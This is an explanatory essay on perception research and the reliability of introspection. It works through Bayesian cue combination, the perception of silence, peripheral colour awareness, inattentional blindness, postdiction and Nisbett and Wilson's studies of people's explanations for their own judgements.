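The derivation is like the one for speed, but with a second signal in place of the prior. Suppose a light and a sound come from one position s. The eyes register the position as xV with noise σV, and the ears register it as xA with noise σA. If every position is equally likely beforehand, then

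p(s | xV, xA) ∝ exp[−(xV − s)²/2σV²] × exp[−(xA − s)²/2σA²]

The peak is where (xV − s)/σV² + (xA − s)/σA² = 0. Solving for s gives

estimate = wV × xV + wA × xA

wV = (1/σV²) / (1/σV² + 1/σA²), and wA = 1 − wV

Each signal's weight is proportional to its *reliability*, 1/σ², where σ is the signal's noise. If a light at 0° has noise of 1° and a sound at 10° has noise of 3°, their reliabilities are 1 and 1/9. The light gets 90 per cent of the weight, so the person hears the sound near 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1°. If blurring the light raises its noise to 6°, its reliability falls to 1/36 and its weight to 20 per cent. The person then hears the sound near 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8°, and the light's apparent position shifts towards the sound.

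Alais and Burr first measured how precisely people could locate lights and clicks separately. Their estimates varied by about 6° for clicks, and from about 1° for the smallest patches of light to about 20° for the most blurred. Alais and Burr then presented two pairs, each made up of a light and a click, and asked which pair was further left. In one pair the light and click were up to 10° apart, and in the other they came from the same place. The pairs could come in either order. People's answers followed the light when the patches were small, the click when they were very blurred, and the average of the two positions when they were in between. The formula predicted these results from the separate measurements, without any further fitting.

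The optimal-combination model also predicts that people will locate an event more precisely from a light and a click together than from either alone. If σV² and σA² are the variances of the visual and auditory estimates, the variance of the combined estimate is σV²σA²/(σV² + σA²), so two equally noisy signals should improve precision by a factor of √2, or about 1.414. Alais and Burr measured an average improvement of 1.425 in six people. Someone who relied on the light in some trials and the click in others might give an average position in between, but wouldn't become more precise. The improvement is therefore good evidence that people combine the signals.

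However, their observers had a lot of practice, and a 2003 experiment by Peter Battaglia and colleagues found that people relied on vision more than the formula predicted. Other evidence supports the main idea. *Broad generalisation of the ventriloquism aftereffect across sound frequencies* reports that a light shifted the apparent position of narrowband sounds, which are hard to locate, more than it shifted that of broadband sounds. Making a signal worse had the predicted effect here, but not when Rideaux and Welchman made the speed of moving patterns harder to judge.

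### When to keep sight and sound apart

The formula goes wrong if the light and the sound come from different sources. With a lamp straight ahead and a dog barking 60° to the right, it would put the bark 6° from the lamp. Before combining two signals, the brain has to judge whether they have the same source, a problem known as *causal inference*. As with the hollow mask, the answer depends on the prior odds and the strength of the evidence, which here is how much more probable the signals are with one source than with two.

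In the example with the sharp light, noise alone would usually separate the two signals by only about √(1² + 3²), or 3.2°, so a gap of 10° suggests two sources. If an unrelated sound could come from anywhere in a 90° range, the 10° gap is about 13 times more probable with two sources than with one. Someone who started at even odds should therefore give a single source a probability of only 7 per cent. Weighting the estimates for one source (1°) and two sources (10°) by their probabilities gives 0.07 × 1° + 0.93 × 10°, so the person hears the sound at about 9.4°. With a gap of only 3°, the probability of one source is 88 per cent, and the sound seems to come from about 0.6°.

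People hear a sound that is 10° away as near 1° only if they are almost sure beforehand that there is one source. Seeing a puppet's mouth move in time with the voice could make them that sure. If it made one source 1,000 times more likely than two before they took the positions into account, their estimate of the sound's position would be about 1.1°. Alais and Burr encouraged a similar assumption by asking people to imagine each light and click as a ball hitting the screen.

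Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) tested this theory in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*. Nineteen people saw a brief pattern and heard a burst of noise, each at one of five positions, and reported the position of each. The further apart the two were, the less the pattern shifted the apparent position of the noise. A model that inferred the number of sources accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the pooled answers. A model that always combined the signals accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in the bias.

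The theory also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people had to say whether a light and a sound had one source. When they said "two", they tended to point to a place further from the light than the sound really was. Körding and colleagues' model produces the same pattern without the light pushing the sound's apparent position away, although the result looks like such a push. On some trials, random error in hearing makes the sound seem further from the light than it is, and people are likely to say "two" on those trials. Sorting trials by what people report can therefore create an effect that isn't present in the trials as a whole.

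### Whether people hear silence

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people hear the silence when music stops, or hear nothing and infer that it is quiet. On one view, people can hear only sounds, so they must infer silence. Introspection doesn't settle this, because people would say "I noticed the silence" in either case.

In *The perception of silence*, Goh, Phillips and Firestone (2023) investigated whether people hear silence or only infer it. They used illusions in which sounds distort the apparent passage of time. For example, one long tone seems to last longer than two short tones that take up the same total time. The usual explanation is that the auditory system divides what it hears into events and that this affects how long they seem. The researchers replaced the tones with silences. If people only infer silence, there is no obvious reason why it should produce the same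 distortion.

Researchers played people the noise of a restaurant, market, train or playground, or white noise, and interrupted it with either one silence or two. When the single silence lasted as long as the two-silence sequence from start to finish, people judged the single silence to be longer 66 per cent of the time, the same figure as in the original illusion with tones.

The single silence contained more silence than the interrupted sequence, in which noise returned for a ninth of the time. But people still tended to choose the single silence when the amounts of silence were equal and the interrupted sequence was longer overall, which suggests they weren't just comparing amounts of silence. The illusion also appeared when people held down a key for as long as a sequence had seemed to last, so it doesn't depend on choosing between two answers.

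Another possible explanation was that the returning noise distracted people. To test this, the researchers compared it with a bird chirp of the same loudness and length, which sounds as if it occurs during one continuous silence. People reproduced the silence with the chirp as longer than the two separate silences, although both were interrupted.

In a second illusion, people judged two brief tones to be further apart in time when the tones fell within a silence that interrupted background noise than when there was no background noise. This still happened when the comparison trials included a burst of noise to produce similar surprise, and when people gave their answers in noise in both conditions.

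In the last of the seven experiments, people heard an organ note and the rumble of an engine together. One of the sounds stopped four times, and then either the same sound or the other one stopped. People judged the last silence to be longer when the other sound had stopped, and the points of subjective equality differed by about 66 milliseconds. An unexpected tone in a series of identical tones produces a similar effect.

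The researchers recruited 1,000 people in total. Probably few of them reasoned their way to these answers, because they would have had to know which way each illusion went and apply it to silence. Memory is also a poor explanation for the first illusion, since people tend to remember a period with more events as longer, not shorter.

The results are strong evidence that the mind treats a silence as an event in its own right. It is less certain that people *hear* silence. Goh and colleagues also found that one long disappearance of a visible object seems longer than two short ones, so the distortion might come from a general system for timing events that takes input from both hearing and sight. Their experiments also tested only silences that interrupt a sound, so they don't show whether anyone could hear complete silence with nothing before or after it. But anyone who thinks that silence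 is only inferred now has to explain why the inference makes the same mistakes about time as hearing does.

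## How to check reports about the edges of vision and unnoticed objects

Experimenters can fairly easily check a report about one line, one syllable or one silence by varying the thing it describes. People also make claims about the general character of their experience, such as "I see the whole scene in front of me sharply and in colour". Experimenters can test what someone can make out away from where they are looking, or change part of a scene and ask whether the person noticed. It is harder to infer from those results what the person's experience was like.

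### A playing card at the edge of view

In 1991, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a test that needs only a pack of cards. The viewer draws a card without looking at it, stares at a point straight ahead, and holds the card at arm's length, just out of view to one side. The viewer then moves it slowly towards the centre, keeping their eyes still, and notes when they can tell its colour, suit and value. According to Schwitzgebel, most people are astonished at how close to the centre the card has to come. Some can't tell a jack from a queen when the card is almost straight ahead.

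People see fine detail only with the *fovea*, a small area of the retina that covers the 1 or 2 degrees around the point of gaze, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. A playing card at the same distance is about 6 degrees wide, so most of it lies outside the sharpest region even when someone looks straight at it.

Schwitzgebel attributes both people's surprise and their mistake about the desk to their habit of looking straight at whatever they ask themselves about. To break this habit, he suggests letting your eyes wander over a book cover while you attend to how the parts you aren't looking at appear. Most people he has talked through such exercises end up saying that clarity falls off within a few degrees of where they are looking.

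He accepts that the card alone shows only that people overestimate what they can make out. Their experience might still be sharper than that, because knowledge of a scene could fill in its details, and people looking at an unknown card with a fixed gaze have no such knowledge. He relies more on people changing their minds. Either their first, untrained introspection was wrong, or the more careful introspection that changed their minds was. In both cases, someone reflecting calmly on their current experience made a large mistake about it.

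Reflection might change the experience, in which case people were right both times. Schwitzgebel replies that they would then have missed a dramatic change in their own experience between the two judgements, so they still wouldn't be good introspectors. The reports also came from informal conversations with Schwitzgebel, who had a theory. He says he hopes he hasn't browbeaten anyone, but suggestion could explain why some people changed their minds.

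### When the colour drains away

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested the belief that we see the whole scene in colour. They gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes and surrounded them with filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsing or a group dancing in the street. Participants had no task except to look around. They saw four scenes in full colour for 20 seconds each. Seven seconds into the fifth, the colour began to fade everywhere except in a circle around the point of gaze, which moved with their eyes so that they found colour wherever they looked. The fade took 5 seconds, and the surroundings stayed grey for the last 8.

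There were 40 people in each of four groups, and the circle was a different size for each group:

| Radius of the coloured circle | People who noticed nothing |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

The 30 per cent figure is more striking than the 83 per cent figure because the smallest circle covered less than 5 per cent of the visual field, and the colour inside it started to fade 4 degrees from the point of gaze. The largest circle left a fairly narrow grey border when people looked straight ahead, because the headset's picture reached only about 45 degrees from its centre.

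The researchers counted people as unaware only if they answered "no" to every question. They first asked four, ranging from whether anything had seemed strange to whether the colours had been different. Then they put people back in the same scene, switched the outer colour on and off, explained what had happened and asked whether they had noticed it before. During this last step everyone could see the difference plainly, and many were amazed to have missed it.

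The outer retina's limits can't explain the result, because it has plenty of colour-sensitive cells and people identify colours there almost as well as at the centre if the coloured patches are large enough. Cohen and colleagues think the main cause is attention, which in everyday looking stays close to where the eyes are pointed or about to move. In a second experiment, 20 people who knew about the loss of colour watched for it and pressed a button when they saw it. They caught it about half the time when the circle's radius was 37.5 degrees, a size at which most unsuspecting people would presumably have missed it.

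The first experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about experience. It had no group that answered the same questions after a scene in full colour, so we don't know how readily people would have said "yes" when nothing had happened. The colour also disappeared gradually. People can miss gradual changes even when asked to report any they see, as in an experiment Nico Orlandi describes in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, an exchange among philosophers and neuroscientists about how rich visual experience is. Cohen's participants may therefore have missed the change from colour to grey without forming any view about whether the edges of the scene were still in colour.

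Two later experiments tested whether people think they see colour everywhere because they remember the colours of a familiar place and their brains fill them in. If so, people who know a scene well should be worse at noticing when colour disappears from its edges. Nautilus' *We're Not So Blind to Detail After All* (2023) reports that Cohen and other researchers instead found that people who had already seen a picture were better at noticing that its outer parts were scrambled or grey.

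*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in virtual reality. Twelve people studied five scenes. Before turning their heads towards a view, half of the people saw the neighbouring part of the same scene and half saw a plain grey image. On the last trial, the view was grey outside a central circle. Two of the six people who had seen the neighbouring part noticed this, and none of the others did.

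Each group had six people, so a third is probably two. If two of the twelve would have noticed anyway, chance would put both in the first group about 23 per cent of the time. The result agrees with the picture experiment but adds little to it. Both suggest that familiarity helps people notice what is missing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that memory simply fills in the gap.

### Wrong about experience or wrong about ability

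Cohen says in Science News Explores' *You don't see as much color as you think*, "We think we're aware of more than we are", and adds that people are bad at knowing their limits. The first remark is about experience, but the second could be about ability, and evidence for one isn't always evidence for the other.

Someone asked during those 8 grey seconds whether the whole scene looked coloured might say "yes". Their brain may be supplying colour at the edges, in which case they are wrong about the scene but right about how it looks, like someone who sees the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal. Or the edges may not look any particular colour, and they may be assuming the colour is there because they have found it everywhere they looked. In that case they are misdescribing their experience.

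The neuroscientists Andrew Haun, Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya, whose article prompted the symposium, favour the first description. They think an illusory experience of colour is still an experience of colour, so showing that a screen was grey doesn't refute someone who says it looked coloured. Cohen and colleagues admit that it is extremely difficult to tell whether someone sees that a tree is green or only knows it.

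There is good evidence that the centre of vision can change how the edges look. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) reviews work on the *uniformity illusion*, which Marte Otten and colleagues described in 2017. People stare at the middle of a pattern whose outer part differs from its centre, for example in colour or dot size. After some seconds, the outer part often seems to change until it matches the centre.

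A person might report that a pattern looks uniform only because they have stopped attending to its edges. Otten and colleagues tested this in 2026 by waiting until people reported a uniform pattern and then changing the centre to match the original outer part. The pattern was now physically uniform, so anyone who had been ignoring the edges should have seen it as uniform. But many people went on seeing the outer part as it had looked during the illusion, and this affected the colours and sizes they chose when asked to reproduce it.

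Expectations about objects also affect the colours people see. A grey banana, for example, looks slightly yellow. Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani found that this effect was stronger 10 degrees from the point of gaze than at the centre, as Bayes' rule predicts if colour signals from the edges of vision are noisier.

A rival explanation, *subjective inflation*, is that people overrate what they see at the edges. *Defending subjective inflation* defines it as a difference in people's subjective ratings between two conditions in which they perform equally well. Beatson and colleagues doubt that it can explain everything. In *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, by Toscani and others, people judged the tilt of one striped patch at the centre of vision and another 30 degrees away, then said which answer was more likely to be right. When they were equally accurate at both, they tended to trust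 the central one more. But when people recognised a beach or a forest from either the centre or the surroundings of a picture, they trusted the surroundings more.

If people overrated their peripheral vision in general, they should have done so in both experiments. However, participants were attending to the edges in these tasks, which people mostly don't do in ordinary life. *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* accepts that inflation could play a major role where people aren't attending. Even there, inflation need not mean that experience is empty. *An embarrassment of richnesses* points out that when inattentive people wrongly report a striped patch, researchers who believe in inflation usually say that these people have an illusory experience of stripes, and an illusory experience is as much a part of someone's visual field as an accurate one.

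The strongest evidence for filling in comes from experiments in which people stare at a pattern for several seconds, but in ordinary looking the eyes move three or four times a second. Nobody has shown that filling in happened in Cohen's headset experiments. For now, those results are stronger evidence that people overestimate what they would notice than that they are wrong about how things look to them.

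### Changes that people expect to notice

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a change in a scene when something briefly interrupts the view. *The hazards of perception*, a study of driver education, describes a demonstration in which a picture of a road alternates with a copy that has a car or a pedestrian removed, with a blank screen between the two. The blank makes the whole picture flicker, which hides the local flicker that would otherwise make the change easy to see, so people can search for a long time. In a more elaborate version by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, an experimenter started a conversation with a pedestrian, and a different person took the experimenter's place while workmen carried a door between them. Only half of the pedestrians noticed the switch.

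Simons and Ambinder (2005) say that most people who haven't heard of change blindness are confident they would notice such a swap, or two people in a photograph exchanging heads during the viewer's eye movement. Half of the observers missed the exchanged heads too. *Change blindness blindness* looked for the mistaken belief behind this confidence. People missed more changes when they weren't looking for them, especially in complicated scenes, but they predicted they would do equally well either way.

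This is a clear error about ability, but it is weaker evidence about experience. To notice that the man has changed, the pedestrian has to see the first face, remember it, see the second and compare the two. Someone who saw both faces clearly could still fail at the comparison. The pedestrian might therefore be right to say "I could see him clearly" despite being wrong to say "I'd have noticed if he had turned into someone else."

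People are also much better at judging individual answers than at predicting their performance in general. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, people detected about 75 per cent of changes, and their confidence ratings for each answer generally matched their accuracy. They were more confident when something had changed than when nothing had, although they were no more accurate. They may have understood that failing to see a change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

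### People who say they noticed nothing

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something else. In the best-known example, published by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, people count the passes in a film of a basketball game, and about half fail to report a woman in a gorilla suit who walks through it. Researchers usually ask people whether they noticed anything unusual. Many have concluded from the "no" answers that people see nothing they aren't attending to, but a cautious person might say "no" after catching a vague glimpse of something.

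In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone and colleagues tested whether people who say they did not notice an object may still have seen something of it. The study included about 25,000 people, each of whom could be surprised only once. In the first of five experiments, people judged which arm of a cross was longer after seeing it for a fifth of a second. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared at one side of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers told them that there had been a line and asked them to guess which side it was on. If they had seen nothing, about half should have guessed correctly, but 63.6 per cent did.

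The second experiment used a red or blue line and asked people its colour. Some people were shown no line, and 78 per cent of them guessed "blue". A researcher who counted correct answers without allowing for this preference could wrongly conclude that people had seen a blue line or missed a red one. After correcting for the preference, Nartker and colleagues still found that people who had denied noticing anything did slightly better than chance at naming the colour.

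The fifth experiment was closer to the gorilla film. People counted how often white squares bounced off the sides of a box, and for most of them an orange or green shape crossed the display for 5 seconds. Of those who had a shape to see, 71 per cent said they had noticed something. So did about 7.3 per cent of those who didn't, after a small statistical correction. With the usual formulas for sensitivity and the criterion,

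d′ = z(0.71) − z(0.073) = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0

c = −½ × (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

The positive c means the group leaned towards "no". With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, 84 per cent would have said "yes" when there was a shape and 16 per cent when there wasn't. On this analysis, caution accounts for nearly half of the people who seemed blind to the shape.

The analysis treats thousands of people as a single observer, which Nartker and colleagues call a "super subject". It has to pool their answers because nobody can be surprised twice in the same way, but pooling can hide differences between people. Suppose that 69 per cent of people saw the shape perfectly and said so, while the other 31 per cent saw nothing and said "yes" 7.3 per cent of the time, just like people who were shown no shape. The overall hit rate would be 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.073, or 0.71. That gives exactly the same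 d′ and c, even though nobody who saw the shape denied it.

The value of c therefore can't show that individuals saw more than they reported. Evidence for that has to come from the follow-up questions, which people who saw nothing should answer no better than chance. In the fifth experiment, the 2,339 people who denied noticing a shape did slightly better than chance on its form (d′ = 0.23) and colour (d′ = 0.12), equivalent to about 55 and 52 per cent correct for an unbiased guesser. They did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on.

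In the reviews published with *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, one reviewer used the mixture idea to estimate how many people in the first experiment were really blind to the line. Of the 107 who denied noticing it, 68 chose the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If 39 people guessed wrongly, about 39 others probably guessed correctly, which leaves about 29 who knew something. Counting those 29 as having noticed the line reduces the rate of blindness from 28.6 to 20.9 per cent. On this view, inattentional blindness is real, but earlier researchers somewhat exaggerated it.

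Nartker and colleagues reject the calculation because it divides people into those who saw the line and those who didn't. They think awareness comes in degrees, and that most of the 107 may have had a faint impression of the line. People with a faint impression would sometimes get the side wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone saw nothing. The totals are consistent with either 29 people seeing the line well enough to place it or all 107 seeing it dimly.

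Their third experiment, with more than 5,000 people in the analysis, asked how confident people were. Even the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance at saying which side the line was on, with a d′ of 0.34. The reviewer objected that 18 of them were also highly confident about the side, and suspected that they had misread the questions. Fourteen of the 18 were right, and the reviewer thought the effect would probably vanish without the 18. The published d′ implies that about 121 of the 204 answered correctly. Without the 18, about 107 of 186 would be correct, or 58 per cent, so the effect would be weaker and close to the limit of statistical significance, but it would probably not disappear.

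A second reviewer, who had worked on the colour experiment, pointed out that researchers in many earlier studies counted people as blind only after asking them several questions and even telling them what had happened. Nartker and colleagues reply that these are usually still yes-or-no questions. Someone who has said "no" once may also be reluctant to take it back. The reply applies to Cohen's four questions, though his participants could easily have changed their answers when they saw the colour switching on and off.

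The same reviewer asked whether better-than-chance guessing shows awareness. When researchers flash a word and quickly cover it with a pattern, people may say they saw nothing and are only guessing, yet still guess better than chance. Many psychologists regard this as unconscious perception. Nartker and colleagues answer that when healthy people deliberately and correctly report a feature, we should assume they were conscious of it unless we have a strong reason not to. They call this conclusion tentative, and their experiments don't test it.

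Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, tried to test whether people consciously see unnoticed objects and immediately forget them. People tracked moving items on 300 trials, and a cue such as an arrow briefly appeared on half of them. If people had consciously seen the cues and forgotten them, the cues they reported missing should have affected them in the same way as those they reported seeing. The effects differed, and Rensink concludes that people mostly fail to perceive such objects rather than merely forget them, and that much visual processing happens without conscious experience. His results count against forgetting as the main explanation, but a very faint experience might also have different effects from a clear one.

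Nartker's experiments are good evidence that people who say "I didn't notice anything" may still have taken in some information. They are weaker evidence that these people were wrong about their experience. To answer "Did you notice anything unusual?", people have to decide what counts as noticing and as unusual, so someone with a dim impression of a line could honestly say yes or no.

### Whether experience outruns report

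None of these experiments rules out the view that people experience far more than they can report. The classic evidence for that view is an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed arrays of letters, for example three rows of four, for about a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only three or four. Sperling then played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to tell people which row to report. They could name about three of the four letters in that row, whichever it was. Since they didn't know beforehand which row they would need, about nine of the twelve letters must have been available when the tone sounded.

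The philosopher Ned Block argues that people experience all or nearly all of the letters, as they say they do, but can hold only a few in memory long enough to report them. He says that experience *overflows* cognitive access. If he is right, people's claim to have seen every letter is true even though they can't report most of them.

Sperling's results show that information about nine letters survived for a moment, but not that all nine were conscious before the tone. The letters might have stayed in an unconscious store, from which the tone brought one row into experience. In 2009, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider put a few letter-like shapes into the rows that people didn't have to report. People still felt that they had seen only letters, which suggests that they had reconstructed some of the detail they believed they had seen.

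A 2014 experiment by Annelinde Vandenbroucke and colleagues also seemed to support Block. People judged the accuracy of their answers about as well when the answers came from the brief store as when they came from ordinary short-term memory, which would be surprising if the store were unconscious. But Ian Phillips, one of Nartker's co-authors, objects on The Brains Blog that people could give these judgements only about items that a cue had picked out. Everyone agrees that cued items become conscious. The dispute is about whether uncued items are conscious too, and treating them like the cued ones assumes that they are.

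Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher offer a compromise, in which people see a few items in detail and the rest as a summary, such as "many dots, mostly red". They cite an experiment by Timothy Brady and Joshua Tenenbaum in which people compared two grids of coloured dots. When a change altered the overall pattern of colours, people did as well as if they had seen nearly all the dots, but when the pattern stayed similar, they did only as well as if they had seen four or five.

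Haun and colleagues find it inconceivable that anyone's experience could consist of a few real dots and a statistical feeling about the others. They say people in Sperling's experiment could have reported much more if asked, such as that the marks were black, stood in rows and columns and lay on a bright background. Cristian Giron, Hakwan Lau and J. D. Knotts reply that this list sounds like a summary. Both sides can accept the list, so we can't use it to settle the dispute without saying how much detail an experience must have to count as rich.

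Phillips makes the dispute easier to handle by separating two questions that people often treat as one, whether experience is rich and whether it overflows access. Experience could be rich without overflowing access if people could use any part of it when asked the right question, and experiments can test that kind of richness. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* reports evidence against the idea that people take in colours outside their attention without doing worse on the task they are attending to. It recommends using virtual reality with eye tracking, and running experiments that separate the effect of a cue from the effect of distance from the centre of vision. Researchers could also combine Cohen's headsets with Otten's method. If the brain supplies colour to a grey surround, that colour might linger briefly and affect how people match a patch that appears there next.

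Overflow itself is harder to test, because a correct response to an item shows that the person had access to it, so no response can reveal an experience without access. Block accepts this and proposes choosing the theory that best fits the psychological and neural evidence together. If the brain activity that accompanies undisputed experiences also occurred for all twelve letters, that would support his view. But researchers identify that activity largely by comparing trials on which people say they saw something with trials on which they say they didn't. If people sometimes say no despite having a faint experience, as Nartker and colleagues suspect, some of the activity that researchers have labelled unconscious may actually accompany experience.

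## How to check reports about the timing of an experience and the causes of a judgement

The tone in George Sperling's experiment may have made people conscious of letters that had already disappeared. Some illusions give clearer evidence that a later event can change what people report about an earlier one.

### How a later event changes an earlier one

If a spot flashes on a screen and another flashes nearby a moment later, people see a single spot move from one place to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the two spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried this in 1976 with a red spot followed by a green one. People reported that the spot started out red and abruptly turned green partway across, and they could use a pointer to show where it changed.

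In 1992, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne used this *colour phi* effect to question what reports can establish about the timing of experience. The green spot appeared 200 milliseconds after the red one. A spot moving steadily between them would be halfway across after about 100 milliseconds, before the green spot appeared. People reported the colour change on their very first trial, so they hadn't learned which colour to expect. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that the brain can't have supplied the change until light from the green spot had reached the eye.

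Something similar happens with touch. In 1972, Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick tapped people's arms in a steady rhythm, for example five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm. It felt as if a small animal were hopping up the arm in even steps, so the illusion became known as the *cutaneous rabbit*. People felt even the second tap some way up from the wrist. But on catch trials with only the five wrist taps, they felt all five at the wrist, so the later taps must have changed where people felt the earlier ones.

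In the *flash-lag illusion*, a flash exactly in line with a moving object seems to lag behind it. One explanation is that the visual system compensates for its own delays by predicting where the moving object is now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* explains, it can't do this for an unexpected flash.

David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski tested this explanation in 2000 with a ring that travelled round a circle. The ring always followed the same path until a disc flashed, then carried on, stopped or reversed. When the ring carried on, the disc had to be about 5 degrees further round the circle to look centred in it. When the ring reversed, the disc had to be about 6 degrees the other way, and when the ring stopped, there was no illusion. A forecast based on the earlier path would have put the ring in the same place each time. People's reports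 about the moment of the flash instead depended on movement up to about 80 milliseconds after it.

Eagleman and Sejnowski call this *postdiction*. Their result is hard to explain by extrapolation alone, because even if the visual system withdraws its forecast when the ring stops, a later event is still changing the position that people report. The exact mechanism is less certain. Krekelberg and Lappe (2001) describe rival theories, in which the brain processes moving objects and flashes with different delays or combines position signals over time, and the Illusions Index's *Flash-lag Illusion* notes that researchers still don't agree.

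### Two accounts of the same report

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways the brain could produce a report of a moving spot that changes colour. In the *Stalinesque* account, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain adds the movement and the colour change before the person is conscious of anything. The person then experiences the finished sequence and remembers it correctly. In the *Orwellian* account, named after the ministry that rewrites history in *1984*, the person is conscious of a still red spot and then a still green one. A fraction of a second later, a false memory of movement replaces the memory of both spots.

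The report "It looked as if it turned green halfway" is a true claim about appearance on the Stalinesque account and a false one on the Orwellian account, though the person is equally sincere on both.

A quick reaction doesn't settle the matter. Suppose people have to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to press just as fast when a green spot follows as when it doesn't, because deliberate responses are too quick to include a 200-millisecond delay. An Orwellian will say that people must have been conscious of the red spot before the green one appeared, while a Stalinist will say that the brain detected the red spot and started the button press unconsciously. The person can't settle it by introspection either, since a false memory of movement would seem just like a true one.

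The same problem arises when one brief flash hides an earlier one. People report only the later flash, yet they do better than chance when they have to guess whether there were two. They may never have been conscious of the earlier flash, or they may have been conscious of it and immediately forgotten it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne go further and argue that over such short times there may be no fact about which account is right. They accept that the distinction makes sense over longer periods. If someone tampers with your memory on Monday so that you falsely recall seeing a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, you still didn't see her on Sunday. But different parts of the brain work out shape, colour and movement at different times, and there is no one place where the results come together for the person to experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne therefore deny that the red spot must have become conscious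 at an exact moment.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument about evidence is stronger than their conclusion that there is no real difference between the two accounts. Reports and reaction times can't separate the accounts, but this doesn't establish the conclusion, because two different histories can leave identical traces. Dennett and Kinsbourne also need their theory of how consciousness is spread across the brain. Someone with a different theory might hold that experience begins with a particular kind of brain activity, but they would have to identify that activity without relying on disputed cases like this one.

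Eagleman's interpretation of his own experiment is closer to the Stalinesque account. In the Salk Institute's *We Live In The Past, Salk Scientists Discover*, he compares perception to a "live" television show broadcast about three seconds late to allow for editing. His data don't require this interpretation, because people answered after the ring had carried on, stopped or reversed, and a memory revised by then would have led to the same answers. Yamada, Kawabe and Miyazaki, in *Awareness Shaping or Shaped by Prediction and Postdiction*, cite further behavioural and brain studies in support of postdiction. These studies strengthen the case that the brain uses later events to interpret earlier ones, but they don't by themselves establish whether it does so before or after people become conscious of the earlier events.

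The order in which people experience events may also differ from the order in which their brains register them. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare the brain to an empire that communicates by letter. News of a battle may reach Calcutta before news of an earlier treaty, but the dates on the letters show which came first. Robert Efron found in 1973 that people's brains could use the order of two brief sounds, flashes or vibrations even when the gap was too short for them to say which came first. They could still tell apart pairs that differed only in their order.

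This matters for Benjamin Libet's experiments on voluntary movement. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note where a revolving spot was when they formed the intention. They reported times 350 to 400 milliseconds after a build-up of brain activity had started, and Libet concluded that the brain begins such actions unconsciously. An error of 80 milliseconds, as in the flash-lag illusion, would be too small to explain that gap. But Libet's method relies on people correctly matching the spot's position to the start of an intention, and there is no separate record of when the intention started.

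### The stockings and the detergent

A person's claim about what caused a judgement should be easier to check, because an experimenter can vary the supposed cause and see whether the judgement changes. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a series of small studies that did this.

In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewer asked. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but suggested that people used to shopping around may hold off on choosing the first things they see.

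In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence their answers in a later task. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight pairs of this kind raised the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent" or "My mother uses Tide".

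Some of those reasons may have been correct. If 10 per cent of students would have given the intended answer anyway, then about half of the 20 per cent who gave it after learning the pair didn't need the pair to think of it. The experiment shows that the students as a group overlooked an influence, but not which of them were wrong.

When asked directly, about a third of the students did say that the word pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who said this with the number whom the pair had probably influenced. The first number ranged from zero to 244 per cent of the second, so for some words far more students claimed an influence than were likely to have been influenced.

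People also reported influences that had no effect. In a study with 152 students, some read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Others read the extract without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the extract's impact.

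### What outside observers guessed

These mistakes show that people can be wrong about the causes of their judgements, but not where the wrong answers come from. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them. If so, someone who wasn't in the experiment should give much the same answers.

To test this, they described the word-pair study to outside observers and asked how likely each pair was to affect each answer. The observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports about themselves, but both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects. In the Updike study, students who hadn't read the crib passage predicted almost exactly the effect that its readers wrongly reported.

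Observers and subjects did badly in both studies, and they made the same mistakes. This agreement suggests that they were using the same theories, because two groups guessing at random would do equally badly but make different mistakes.

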